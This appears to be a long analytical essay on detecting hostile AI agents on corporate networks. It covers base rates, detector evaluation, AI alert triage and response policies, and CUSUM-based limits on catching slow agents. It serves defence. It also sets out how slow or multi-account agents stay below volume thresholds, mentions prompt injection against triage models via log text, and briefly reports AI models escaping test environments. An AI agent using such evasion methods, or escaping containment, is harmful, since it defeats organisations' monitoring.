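Suppose an organisation has 10 million sessions a day, of which 20 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 18 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. About one alarm in 560 would be real. If each alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to review, the organisation would need about 210 analysts working eight hours each to review a day's alarms.

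The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy alone and ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. If a detector catches every hostile event, its false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of hostile events at that false positive rate, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. But if it catches every hostile event and its false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, the share is only 2%.

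Axelsson thought that even one false alarm for every true one might be too many. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm system at that point, although nobody had yet tested this on security staff. Axelsson also doubted that intrusions would ever grow as fast as the volume of logs. Agents may prove that wrong by making attacks easier to launch, but attacks would have to increase enormously to solve the problem. Even with 200 hostile sessions a day instead of 20, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real.

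Researchers still tend to test detectors on data that contain far too many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or misbehaving agents in records of the agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors themselves. One ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time, but if one session in 50 were an attack, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one.

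### Combining signs

Requiring a second sign removes most false alarms if the two signs are independent. In the example with 10 million sessions, a second sign with the same error rates leaves about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones. Each sign multiplies the odds that a session is hostile by its likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.001 = 900. The odds start at 1 to 500,000, rise to about 1 to 560 after one sign, and reach 1.6 to 1 after two.

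However, the three behavioural signs are not fully independent. A deployment script contacts many machines in parallel and requests secrets within seconds, so a script that sets off the first alarm will probably set off the second too. If such scripts cause 30% of the 10,000 false alarms, requiring both signs leaves about 3,000 instead of 10. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.3 = 3.

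Repeated changes of tactic are a better second sign in this case, because a failed deployment script usually stops or retries the same step. But a penetration test or an administrator's agent can show all three signs. To tell these from an attack, the defender needs other evidence, such as the use of a planted key or data sent to an unfamiliar destination.

Defenders can measure what share of harmless sessions in past logs showed both signs, instead of multiplying the two separate rates. They should also allow one very strong sign to raise an alarm by itself, since always requiring two misses every intruder who shows only one.

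The number of alarms that staff can investigate also limits the threshold. If they can investigate 50 a day and 18 are real, they can handle 32 false alarms a day, or about 3 per million harmless sessions. By the rule of three, a test needs a million harmless sessions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. In this example a million sessions arrive in less than three hours, but three hours of traffic would not include the weekly backup or the end-of-month accounts.

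### Testing on agents the detector has not met

A detector meant for unknown agents needs to be tested on agents that were not used to tune it. If the recorded runs are split at random, runs of the same agent end up in both the tuning and test sets, and the detector can pass by recognising that agent. The classifier that scored 100% on browser agents was tested on agents it had already seen.

The defender should instead hold back whole models and frameworks. Suppose there are five models, each running in four frameworks, for a total of 20 combinations. Holding back one model and one framework leaves 12 combinations for tuning. Of the other eight, three have only a new model, four have only a new framework, and one has both, which makes it the closest to an unknown attacker. The defender can repeat the test until each of the 20 combinations has been the one where both are new.

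*Cochise* (2026) makes part of this easier by providing a simple penetration-testing framework in which researchers can swap the model and compare runs in a common log format. But the defender needs several frameworks.

High accuracy on known agents is weak evidence that a detector will work on new ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues held back each of their 14 models in turn and tested whether the classifier could tell the held-back model's sessions from those of the known models. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random session from the held-back model as more unfamiliar than a random session from a known one. Guessing scores 0.5. Most models scored above 0.60, which is a threshold only a little better than guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite, the model that the classifier had recognised best when it was known, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. The classifier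 had learned how the known models differ from each other, which does not help it detect a new model that resembles one of them.

Detectors can also learn accidental features of the test data. Abbasi and colleagues used two collections of agent records to test whether detectors could find agents that an attacker had hijacked with planted text. One type of detector scored 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the same collection, but 0.52 when they trained it on one and tested it on the other. In one collection, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every attack and in no harmless session. In the other, each category of session had its own template. Similarly, if a defender launches every practice attack from the same machine, the detector could learn to recognise that machine instead of the attacks.

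New tools also caused false alarms. When the researchers hid all tool names from one detector during the test, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. An easy precaution, hiding some names at random during training, kept the rate between 5% and 7%.

The only detector that worked well on both collections was a language model that had not been trained on either. It judged whether each of the agent's actions served the user's request. This supports looking at purpose rather than style, but a defender facing an outside intruder has no user request to compare the actions with. If one session in 50 were an attack, the open-weight version of this detector would still raise 9 to 13 false alarms for every true one, depending on the collection.

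*Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (Iyer, 2026) tested detectors on whole types of attack that had been left out of their training. A detector based mainly on the wording of conversations scored 0.87 on familiar attacks and 0.26 on unknown ones, much worse than guessing. Another, which used only the order of steps such as tool calls, results and errors, scored 0.93 on familiar attacks and 0.97 on unknown ones. These results are encouraging for behavioural detection, but all 2,500 records were synthetic. The second detector's higher score on unknown attacks is also odd, and probably means that the simulated unknown attacks had an unusually obvious structure.

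### Practice attacks and harmless look-alikes

The most realistic test is an authorised attack by real agents on a copy of the network, with the same kinds of servers, accounts and logs but false data. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes test networks of this kind, in which an AI attacker receives an entry point and goals but no script, while AI defenders change the network around it. Active defenders make the test more useful, because an agent that nobody blocks has little reason to change tactics. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), adding AI defenders also reduced attackers' success by between 0% and 55%. The copy needs strong isolation, because OpenAI's models got out of their closed test environments in 2026.

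The copy should also run backups, deployment scripts, crawlers and administrators' agents, and the defender should report a false positive rate for each. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. With one session in 50 hostile, about 12% of its alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and about 4% if they all resembled attacks. Testing only on ordinary harmless sessions can therefore make a detector's alarms seem about three times as reliable as testing only on those that resemble attacks.

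It makes sense to hold back some harmless programs for testing too, because harmless software also changes. Axelsson describes an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on new attacks but false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had not changed between training and testing.

### Counting events and operations

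A detector's results per event can differ greatly from its results per operation. Suppose a test contains one hostile operation of 1,000 events and nine operations of 10 events each. A detector that flags every event in the large operation and nothing else catches 92% of hostile events but only one operation in ten. A detector can also miss most hostile events but catch most operations. If it independently flags just 5% of hostile events, it will almost certainly flag at least one in an operation of 100 events.

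False alarms also accumulate over many events. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per event, a harmless session of 1,000 events has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A published rate therefore means little unless the tester says what counts as one case, such as an event or a session. The tester should also report how far each operation had got when the first alarm came, because an alarm that comes after the last file has been taken is too late to stop the theft.

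Most tests will include few separate operations. If a detector catches nine of the ten operations in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Running the same model and framework another hundred times narrows the interval for that combination, but not for an attacker who uses a different one.

### The time available

Erdem's models typically broke into a weak server within 15 to 30 seconds. The intrusion that Sysdig recorded in May took 68 minutes, and the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated took less than ten hours. Detection takes some of this time. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier, for example, had an average F1 score of only 27% after ten events and needed about 100 events to approach its best score.

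Analysts then have to notice the alarm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed. In a simulated exercise they describe, analysts took an average of eight hours to respond without help from an AI system and 90 minutes with it. If the alarm had come near the start of the ransomware attack, a response eight hours later might have interrupted the end of it. Even 90 minutes would have been too slow for the intrusion in May.

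Defenders can save time by letting AI sort the alarms and by letting software take some protective measures before a person has looked at the case.

### AI-run alert triage

Triage means deciding which alarms to close and which to pass on for investigation. Talos expects agents to take on more of security teams' work as the number of alerts grows, so that people can concentrate on the most important alerts.

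There is some evidence that this works. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite controlled tests in which analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45–61% faster and were more accurate. In the exercise, the AI system also halved the number of alerts that people had to review. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that several cooperating agents produced substantially fewer false positives than a single agent. Other evidence is very thin. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect scores for a triage agent tested on six synthetic alerts.

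The most informative study, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), replayed four days of recorded activity and tested five common ways of organising a language model's work. The model received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding logs. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack, and each of the five methods wrongly closed at least 40% of those.

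Many of these errors followed empty searches. One method closed 99% of the attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but 30% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

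The researchers then designed a system called AIDA, in which one agent investigates an alert and commits to a decision. A second agent challenges the decision without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third either makes the final decision or orders more searching. AIDA needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. With the same model, it wrongly closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on 18.4% of all alerts.

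This is a big improvement, but the researchers tested AIDA on the same alerts whose failures had guided its design, so it may do worse on new ones. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning. The model, GPT-4.1, is old by late-2026 standards, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes even with simpler methods.

A filter with AIDA's error rates would pass on about 17 of the detector's 18 true alarms and about 110 of its 10,000 false ones. A small team could handle that number. The real result would probably be worse, because the false alarms come from sessions that already resemble attacks.

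An attacker can also exploit AI triage, because logs contain text that the attacker wrote, such as file names and commands, and this text may include instructions to the model that reads it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that a system told to reduce alerts may do so at the expense of accuracy. The analysts in the exercise at first checked every output, and let the system make routine decisions alone only after it had proved reliable.

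Checking a random sample of closed alerts is a poor safeguard. In the example, AIDA would wrongly close about one real alarm every two days while correctly closing nearly 10,000 false ones a day, so a daily sample of 100 would hardly ever include a real one. Running authorised attacks from time to time, and seeing whether the triage system closes the alarms they cause, is a better check.

### Matching the response to the evidence

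*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. Fast agents can do more damage during the wait, so it helps to have mild measures that give defenders more time to respond.

| Measure | Effect on an intruder | Cost if the source is harmless |
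|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate of requests per credential | Slows the attack while analysts investigate | Software updates and backups take longer |
| Ask for fresh authentication | Stops an agent that has only a stolen password or key | A person loses a minute; an unattended program may fail |
| Revoke the credential and end its sessions | Closes that way in | Every program that shares the credential stops |
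| Isolate all linked accounts and machines together | Leaves no known way to return | A whole service may stop |

In the May intrusion, a limit of one request a minute per credential could have stretched the attacker's 12 requests for secrets from 22 seconds to 11 minutes.

A measure is worth taking if the odds that the source is hostile are greater than the cost of a mistake divided by the loss the measure would prevent. Suppose stopping an intrusion would prevent a loss of $100,000. Asking a harmless user to log in again costs perhaps $1, so it is worthwhile if the odds are better than 1 to 100,000. Isolating the payroll system costs $20,000 if the alarm is false, so the odds must be better than 1 to 5.

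After one sign, with odds of about 1 to 560, the defender should ask for a new login but leave the payroll system running. After two independent signs, with odds of 1.6 to 1, isolation is justified. But if deployment scripts tend to produce both signs together, the odds are only about 1 to 185, and isolation would usually be a mistake.

### Closing every way in at once

In the ransomware attack, Unit 42 found that the agents had set up overlapping ways to keep their access, including SSH keys, cloud identities, build pipelines, small programs that run on demand in the cloud, and settings that restart containers. If defenders remove five such footholds one at a time and each takes ten minutes, the agents still have at least one way in for 40 minutes after the defenders remove the first, and can use it to restore what they have lost.

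Unit 42 therefore advises defenders to prepare automated procedures that revoke credentials, end login sessions, freeze build pipelines and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. Each step covers a gap in the others. For instance, revoking a password may not end sessions that are already open.

Defenders who act at once can still miss a foothold. If they have an independent 90% chance of finding each of five footholds, they have only a 59% chance of finding all five, so they have to keep watching afterwards. Unit 42 says that agents tend to leave recognisable files, including structured notes and cached Python programs. These may help in the search, although developers' own agents can leave similar files.

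Isolating suspected sources simultaneously also makes mistakes more damaging. If defenders wrongly link two sources, they can take a harmless account offline along with the intruder's, and freezing the build pipeline delays urgent security fixes. An attacker who learns what triggers the procedure could set it off deliberately to shut down a service. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in factories and power stations, blocking traffic can disrupt physical processes, and the same alarm may result from an attack, an equipment fault or normal variation.

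Before an attack, defenders should decide which systems their software may isolate without approval, who can approve isolating the others at night, and how to restore a system after a false alarm. Automatic isolation is reasonable for a payroll system that can wait until morning. A person should usually decide whether to isolate a hospital's patient records or a power station's controls, even though the delay gives an intruder more time.

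## Detecting agents that slow down

A response that takes 90 minutes is too slow for an agent that copies a database within an hour, but quick enough for one that takes a month. An attacker may still prefer to go slowly, because many detectors look for bursts of activity, and an agent that spreads the same actions over weeks doesn't produce any. How much this helps the attacker depends on whether the defender counts events that are suspicious in themselves or measures an excess of ordinary ones.

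### Whether agents do this yet

There is little evidence that attackers slow their agents on purpose. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports one case, in which researchers at the software company ServiceNow found a Chinese attacker with a framework that deliberately slows its agents. The framework runs noisy attacks at the same time to distract the security team. Michael Freeman of ServiceNow said the attacker would take over a building management system, which controls equipment such as heating, and the agent would then make only "a couple of probes every few days".

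This is one researcher's account, and Freeman acknowledged that security companies have an interest in exaggerating the threat from AI. Freeman called the typical attacking agent "a bull in a china shop". The managers of the temporary network at the Black Hat security conference agreed, telling TechTarget that agents scan everything, set off decoys and quickly give themselves away.

Their experience is good evidence that many agents are noisy, but weak evidence that slow ones are rare, because security teams are least likely to notice slow agents and can't observe a months-long operation on a network that exists only for a conference. A few other intrusions were also slow. The Cairn operation, for example, took one action every six and a half minutes. But an agent can also be slow because its model or its target is slow.

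### Failed guesses at any pace

The sequential test for scanners needs about seven contacts to detect a scanner. The time between contacts doesn't matter, because each failed contact counts as evidence whenever it comes. At one contact a second, the alarm comes after seven seconds. At one a day, it comes after a week, and at two every three days, roughly the pace that Freeman described, it comes after ten days. In each case the attacker has examined about seven addresses, so slowing down delays the alarm but doesn't let the attacker learn more before it.

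This is true only if the detector keeps a record of the earlier contacts. Snort's old rule of five addresses in 60 seconds would never flag a source that tried one address a minute. The sequential test needs at least four failures to raise an alarm, so at one contact a day it has to keep its records for at least three days, and usually for about a week.

The detector can have a long memory without using much storage, because it only has to keep one score and one date for each source. The Berkeley laboratory had 190,928 outside sources in a day. Even if that many new ones appeared every day, a year of records at 32 bytes each would take about 2.2 gigabytes.

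The harder problem is that internet addresses move between users. Seven failures in a week from one address could come from several households, and an attacker who changes address resets the count. Counting failures over a long period works better for sources that keep the same identity, such as employees' accounts and the organisation's own machines, including its building management system.

### Keeping score without a final verdict

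A detector with a long memory should not permanently classify a source as harmless, because an intruder could take over that source later. The cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM) avoids this problem by keeping a running score for each source. In its simplest form, it adds one point for a failed contact and subtracts one for a success, but never lets the score fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A year of successful contacts leaves the score at zero, so a later run of failures raises it as quickly as it would for a new source. CUSUM would also have solved the problem of final verdicts in the Taiwan case.

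With the failure rates that Jung and colleagues assumed, 80% for scanners and 20% for harmless sources, the results are:

| Alarm threshold | Average contacts to catch a scanner | Average contacts before a false alarm from a harmless source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6.1 | 560 |
| 8 points | 12.8 | 146,000 |

A harmless account that contacts ten new addresses a day would set off the alarm at the lower threshold about every eight weeks, which is too often if the organisation has thousands of accounts. Doubling the threshold makes false alarms about 260 times rarer but delays detection by fewer than seven contacts, or about a week for an agent that makes one contact a day.

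This favourable trade-off applies to the method in general. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains that if the score is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio and the threshold is h, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least e^h. The delay before a true alarm grows only in proportion to h. Each point in the table equals ln 4, or about 1.39, so a threshold of 8 points corresponds to h = 11.1 and guarantees an average of at least 65,536 contacts before a false alarm.

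### Ordinary events in slightly larger numbers

Slowing down helps an intruder much more when no single event is suspicious. Suppose an employee's account normally reads L = 100 customer records an hour, and an intruder uses it to read d = 20 more. Each read looks like normal work, so the defender can only use the total to detect the intruder.

A CUSUM detector tuned to this theft adds (d/L) × (count − L − d/2) to the score every hour, which here is 0.2 × (count − 110). A normal hour with 100 records lowers the score by 2, so the score stays near zero. An hour with 120 records raises it by 2. If the threshold is h = 10, the alarm goes off after about five such hours.

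In general, the theft adds an average of d²/(2L) an hour. The delay is therefore roughly 2Lh/d² hours, and the intruder takes roughly 2Lh/d records before the alarm:

| Extra records per hour | Delay before the alarm | Records taken by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 hours | 100 |
| 10 | 20 hours | 200 |
| 5 | 80 hours | 400 |

If an attacker halves its pace, detection takes four times as long and the attacker gets twice as much data before it is detected. Slowing down therefore gains it both time and data, whereas it gained only time when detection relied on failed contacts.

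The table slightly exaggerates this advantage, because the same threshold does not produce the same number of false alarms in each row. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas for a detector that updates its score continuously. For this example, the formulas become:

- delay before a true alarm = (2L/d²) × (h − 1 + e^(−h))
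- average time between false alarms = (2L/d²) × (e^h − h − 1)

With h = 10, a detector tuned to 20 extra records raises a false alarm about every 15 months, while one tuned to 5 does so about every 20 years. The defender can therefore use a lower threshold for the slower theft. The next table compares CUSUM with a simpler rule, with each detector allowed one false alarm a year. The simpler rule counts the records read in each hour, starting from zero each time, and raises an alarm if the count exceeds 137.

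| Extra records per hour | CUSUM: delay and records taken | One-hour window: delay and records taken |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 hours, 88 records | 22 hours, 440 records |
| 10 | 15 hours, 150 records | 12 days, 2,800 records |
| 5 | 48 hours, 240 records | 58 days, 6,900 records |

Both detectors use the same counts. CUSUM is much better at detecting the slowest theft because it adds up many small excesses, each of which the window discards after an hour.

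### When the detector does worse

These figures assume that the defender knows the normal rate, that the counts vary only as much as independent events would, that the intruder takes a constant amount, and that the defender has tuned the detector to that amount. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), the standard result for the detection delay applies when the size of the change is known.

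A detector tuned to 20 extra records subtracts points whenever the count is below 110, so a theft of 5 records an hour usually leaves its score near zero. The defender can run several detectors tuned to different amounts, but each one adds false alarms.

Activity on real accounts also varies more than it would if events were independent. If the employee's software reads records in batches of ten, the variance of the hourly count is ten times as large, and so is the detection delay. Detecting 20 extra records an hour would then take about 50 hours instead of five, by which time the intruder would have taken 1,000 records.

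Extra activity is easier to detect, however, when an account is normally quiet. If the same account reads only four records an hour at night, the rough formula gives about three hours to detect an extra five an hour, compared with 80 hours during the day. It therefore makes sense to keep a separate baseline for each part of the day and week.

Many detectors compare an account with its own average over the last 30 days, so a slow theft can raise the baseline used to detect it. With h = 10, one extra record an hour would take about 83 days to detect, and by then the average would have included the theft for weeks. The defender can avoid this by also comparing the account with a fixed period from before the suspected activity, although the account's legitimate work may have changed since then.

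### The square-root law

The number of records an attacker can hide in normal traffic grows only with the square root of time. In 100 hours, the account in the example reads about 10,000 records, with a standard deviation of about 100 (the square root of the total), so an excess well below 100 is hard to notice. In 10,000 hours, the account reads about a million records and the standard deviation is about 1,000, so an attacker with 100 times as long can hide only ten times as many records.

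Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a law of this form for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In their model, Alice sends a message to Bob while Willie, a warden, listens to a noisy channel and tries to decide whether she is transmitting. If Alice uses the channel n times, she can send a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping Willie's decision barely better than a guess. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either Willie is almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

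In the proof, doubling the power of a weak signal roughly quadruples the evidence Willie gets from each use of the channel, and this evidence adds up over n uses. To keep the total constant, Alice has to reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n. The length of her message then grows as n × 1/√n = √n. The CUSUM formula contains d² for the same reason, since halving the extra traffic leaves a quarter of the evidence per hour.

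Event counts follow a similar rule. *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels* (2023) notes that researchers have also studied Poisson channels, in which the receiver counts events much as a server log does. But the law does not apply exactly to theft. Alice needs a secret shared with Bob and must protect her message against noise, while an intruder who reads a record has all of it. The law also limits the amount of data taken but not its value, and the attacker may want only one record.

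For defenders, the most important assumption is that Willie knows how noisy the channel normally is. When he is unsure, Alice can send at a constant rate indefinitely, according to work reviewed in *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017). Similarly, a defender who knows an account's normal rate only to within three records an hour may never notice the theft of three records an hour, or about 26,000 a year. Measuring the normal rate over 1,000 ordinary hours would reduce the typical error to about 0.3 records an hour, if the employee's work stayed the same.

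CUSUM sets a similar limit without needing to know when the theft began. Ramtin and colleagues show that the average amount taken before the alarm can't grow faster than the square root of the time between false alarms. By their formulas, an agent stealing from the example account at any constant pace takes at most about 720 records on average before the alarm, if the defender accepts one false alarm a year and has tuned the detector correctly. Accepting only one false alarm every four years doubles this maximum.

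That limit is harder to maintain in an organisation with many accounts. If it has 5,000 accounts like this one and accepts one false alarm a year from each, its analysts receive about 14 false alarms a day. Cutting that to one false alarm a week across the whole organisation would raise the maximum theft from a single account to about 7,000 records.

The limit also assumes that analysts recognise the theft once the alarm goes off. Against a very slow intruder, the alarm comes little sooner than a false alarm would have. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) calls an attacker covert when the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. If an analyst sees nothing unusual in the latest records, closes the case and resets the score, the intruder can take a similar amount again.

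### Many slow agents at once

An attacker can recover the lost time by using more accounts. Suppose a company limits each account to 100 records an hour. Copying 2,500 records takes one account 25 hours, but eight accounts working in parallel need about three. Each account stays within its limit, so counting records per account doesn't detect the copying.

The numbers are realistic. SecureWorld reports that the agents in the Taiwan operation took more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days. Al-Monitor (2026) adds that, according to Dream, the records came from the justice ministry. Taking 2,500 records in four days averages 26 an hour, so a single account could have copied them within the limit. Using all 85 accounts they had cracked, the agents could have copied them in 18 minutes without exceeding the limit.

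The defender therefore also has to count how many records all accounts combined read from each dataset. Suppose eight accounts each take five extra records an hour on top of their usual 100. Separate detectors with h = 10 need about 80 hours to catch them, and by then the attackers have 3,200 records. A detector that adds the eight accounts together measures 40 extra records an hour on top of 800 and needs only ten hours. By then the attackers have 400 records, as many as a single account taking five extra an hour would have when its own detector caught it.

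Adding accounts together can also hide the theft. If 200 employees use the dataset, the 40 extra records are added to 20,000 others, and the combined detector takes about 250 hours. By the rough formula, a combined count is faster than separate ones only if it covers fewer accounts than the square of the number of hostile ones, which is 64 for eight hostile accounts.

Counting per dataset is therefore most useful for data that few people read, such as personnel files. For a busy customer database, the defender should also keep the separate counts and look for smaller groups whose counts can be added together. Shared keys, hosting or login times could suggest such groups. There are so many possible groups that choosing one because its total looks high would produce many false alarms.

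### What delay costs the attacker

If the daily risk of discovery stays constant, as in Lohn's model, an attacker who takes longer is more likely to be discovered. An attacker who spends one day on each of ten defences, with a 1% chance of discovery per day, has a 90% chance of staying undetected. At ten days per defence, that chance falls to 37%.

But the point of slowing down is to reduce the daily chance. Lohn notes that attackers who could act quickly often choose not to, so as to avoid setting off alerts. Whether they gain depends on how much each risk falls with the pace. For an attacker who does the same job at a tenth of the speed, the changes are roughly:

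| What might expose the attacker | Risk per hour | Risk over the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Failed guesses and other events that are suspicious in themselves | A tenth | Unchanged |
| Extra volume in a busy account | A hundredth | A tenth |
| Audits, routine log reviews and chance discoveries | Unchanged | Up to ten times as high |

The attacker clearly gains only in the second row. A defender who relies entirely on volume alarms is therefore the most vulnerable to slow agents, and would be much less vulnerable if they also investigated single suspicious events and regularly reviewed accounts.

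An attacker who slows down can also lose access without anyone discovering the intrusion. Suppose an employee's stolen login token expires after 12 hours. An 80-hour data theft needs seven tokens, and if stealing each one carries a 5% risk of detection, the total risk is 30%. An attacker who also has the password can request new tokens without stealing them, but only until the employee changes it. A software update may fix the flaw that the attacker used to get in, and the company may move the data or shut down the server.

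An intruder can also lose access because of other attackers' mistakes. Lohn points out that when a defender changes a password or patches a flaw in response to one intruder, everyone else who was using it is locked out too, an effect the model doesn't include. This becomes more likely the longer an intruder stays. The noisy attacks that ServiceNow's researchers described have the same drawback, because they may lead the defender to change passwords that the quiet agent needs.

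An attacker that slows down also loses its main advantage over the defender's staff, which is speed. Analysts who need eight hours to respond are too late for many fast intrusions, but they can respond to a month-long one while nearly all of it is still ahead. Defenders can cause some of this delay themselves. Lohn suggests requiring human approval for risky actions, slowing transfers and temporarily locking accounts.

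An agent probably loses less by waiting than a human intruder does, though. An agent that acts twice a week uses almost no computing power between actions, and its operator can run hundreds of others against different targets in the meantime. The attacker's total output may therefore be high even when each operation is slow.

### How far below the thresholds agents can stay

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to be able to stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors and blend in with the permitted agents that companies use for IT administration. Their summary presents this as a difference from human attackers, which seems doubtful because people have long kept their activity low to avoid detection. The difference is more likely to be in how many attackers can sustain such low activity and how consistently agents keep to a chosen pace.

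Their expectation is well founded for volume thresholds. In the CUSUM figures, even a good detector lets a slow thief take more than a fast one, and a one-hour window may miss the theft for months. The expectation is much less convincing for detection in general, because an agent whose actions fail just as often when it slows down gives the defender just as many chances to catch it.

Slow agents might fail less often because they have more time to study public documentation or think before each step. Fewer failures would give the defender fewer chances to detect them. But none of the cases or studies discussed so far compares the same agent at different speeds, so it is only a guess that slower agents fail less.

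### Signs that survive

To catch fast agents, Unit 42 recommends looking for bursts of requests and parallel logins, but a slow agent may produce neither. Its advice to look for switches between refused and accepted requests can still work if the detector tracks their order instead of counting them per minute. A series of tactic changes has the same likelihood ratio whether it takes a minute or a month, as long as the logs go back far enough.

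Contact with a decoy is the most robust sign when an agent slows down, because ordinary users have no reason to use a planted key at any speed. Tracebit says that agents working for speed and coverage explore broadly, which makes them more likely than a cautious human to touch a decoy. An operator who slows an agent down may also tell it to be careful, which could make contact less likely. Defenders have to leave decoys in place for months and keep records of who read each planted key. Otherwise, they can't trace an alarm in June to a page that an agent opened in January.

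Planted records can protect a dataset in the same way. If five of its records belong to invented people, an intruder who copies a random half of the data has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of reading at least one of them. That chance doesn't depend on how fast the intruder copies or how many accounts it uses. Planted records work best against bulk copying, because an agent that looks up particular people by name may never open one.

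Divided coverage is a less useful sign when agents slow down, because sources spread over several weeks can easily avoid overlapping by chance. The total accessed is still useful. If employees normally open 300 different personnel files a month, and the accounts together have opened 2,000 by the end of March, somebody may be working through the whole collection. An annual audit would produce the same pattern, but the defender can check whether one is under way.

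Shared knowledge also becomes harder to recognise as the gap between learning something and using it grows. In the invented log of the supplier portal, Q took seconds to use what P had learned, so there were only 40 sources to compare. If Q had waited a month, there might have been 30,000 sources and about 450 million pairs, and a likelihood ratio of 250 would be almost worthless.

Random names, like that of the page that linked P to R, solve this problem if they are long enough. A name made of ten random letters and digits has 3.7 × 10^15 possibilities, so a source that requests the page in June is still strongly linked to one that read its name in January. Defenders can easily give internal pages and files such names.

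Connections to forbidden destinations may be the easiest sign to use against the kind of agent that Freeman described. Suppose a building management system has contacted only the same twelve machines for two years. By the rule of three, the chance that it contacts a new machine on any given day is below about 0.4%. A single connection to the payroll server is therefore worth checking, even if no other follows for a week. So is a transfer of data from a database to an outside server that the company has never used.

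Such rules need updating when, for example, a technician connects a new sensor or a supplier moves to another hosting company. They work well for machines with a narrow job but badly for administrators' accounts, because administrators have legitimate reasons to contact almost anything.
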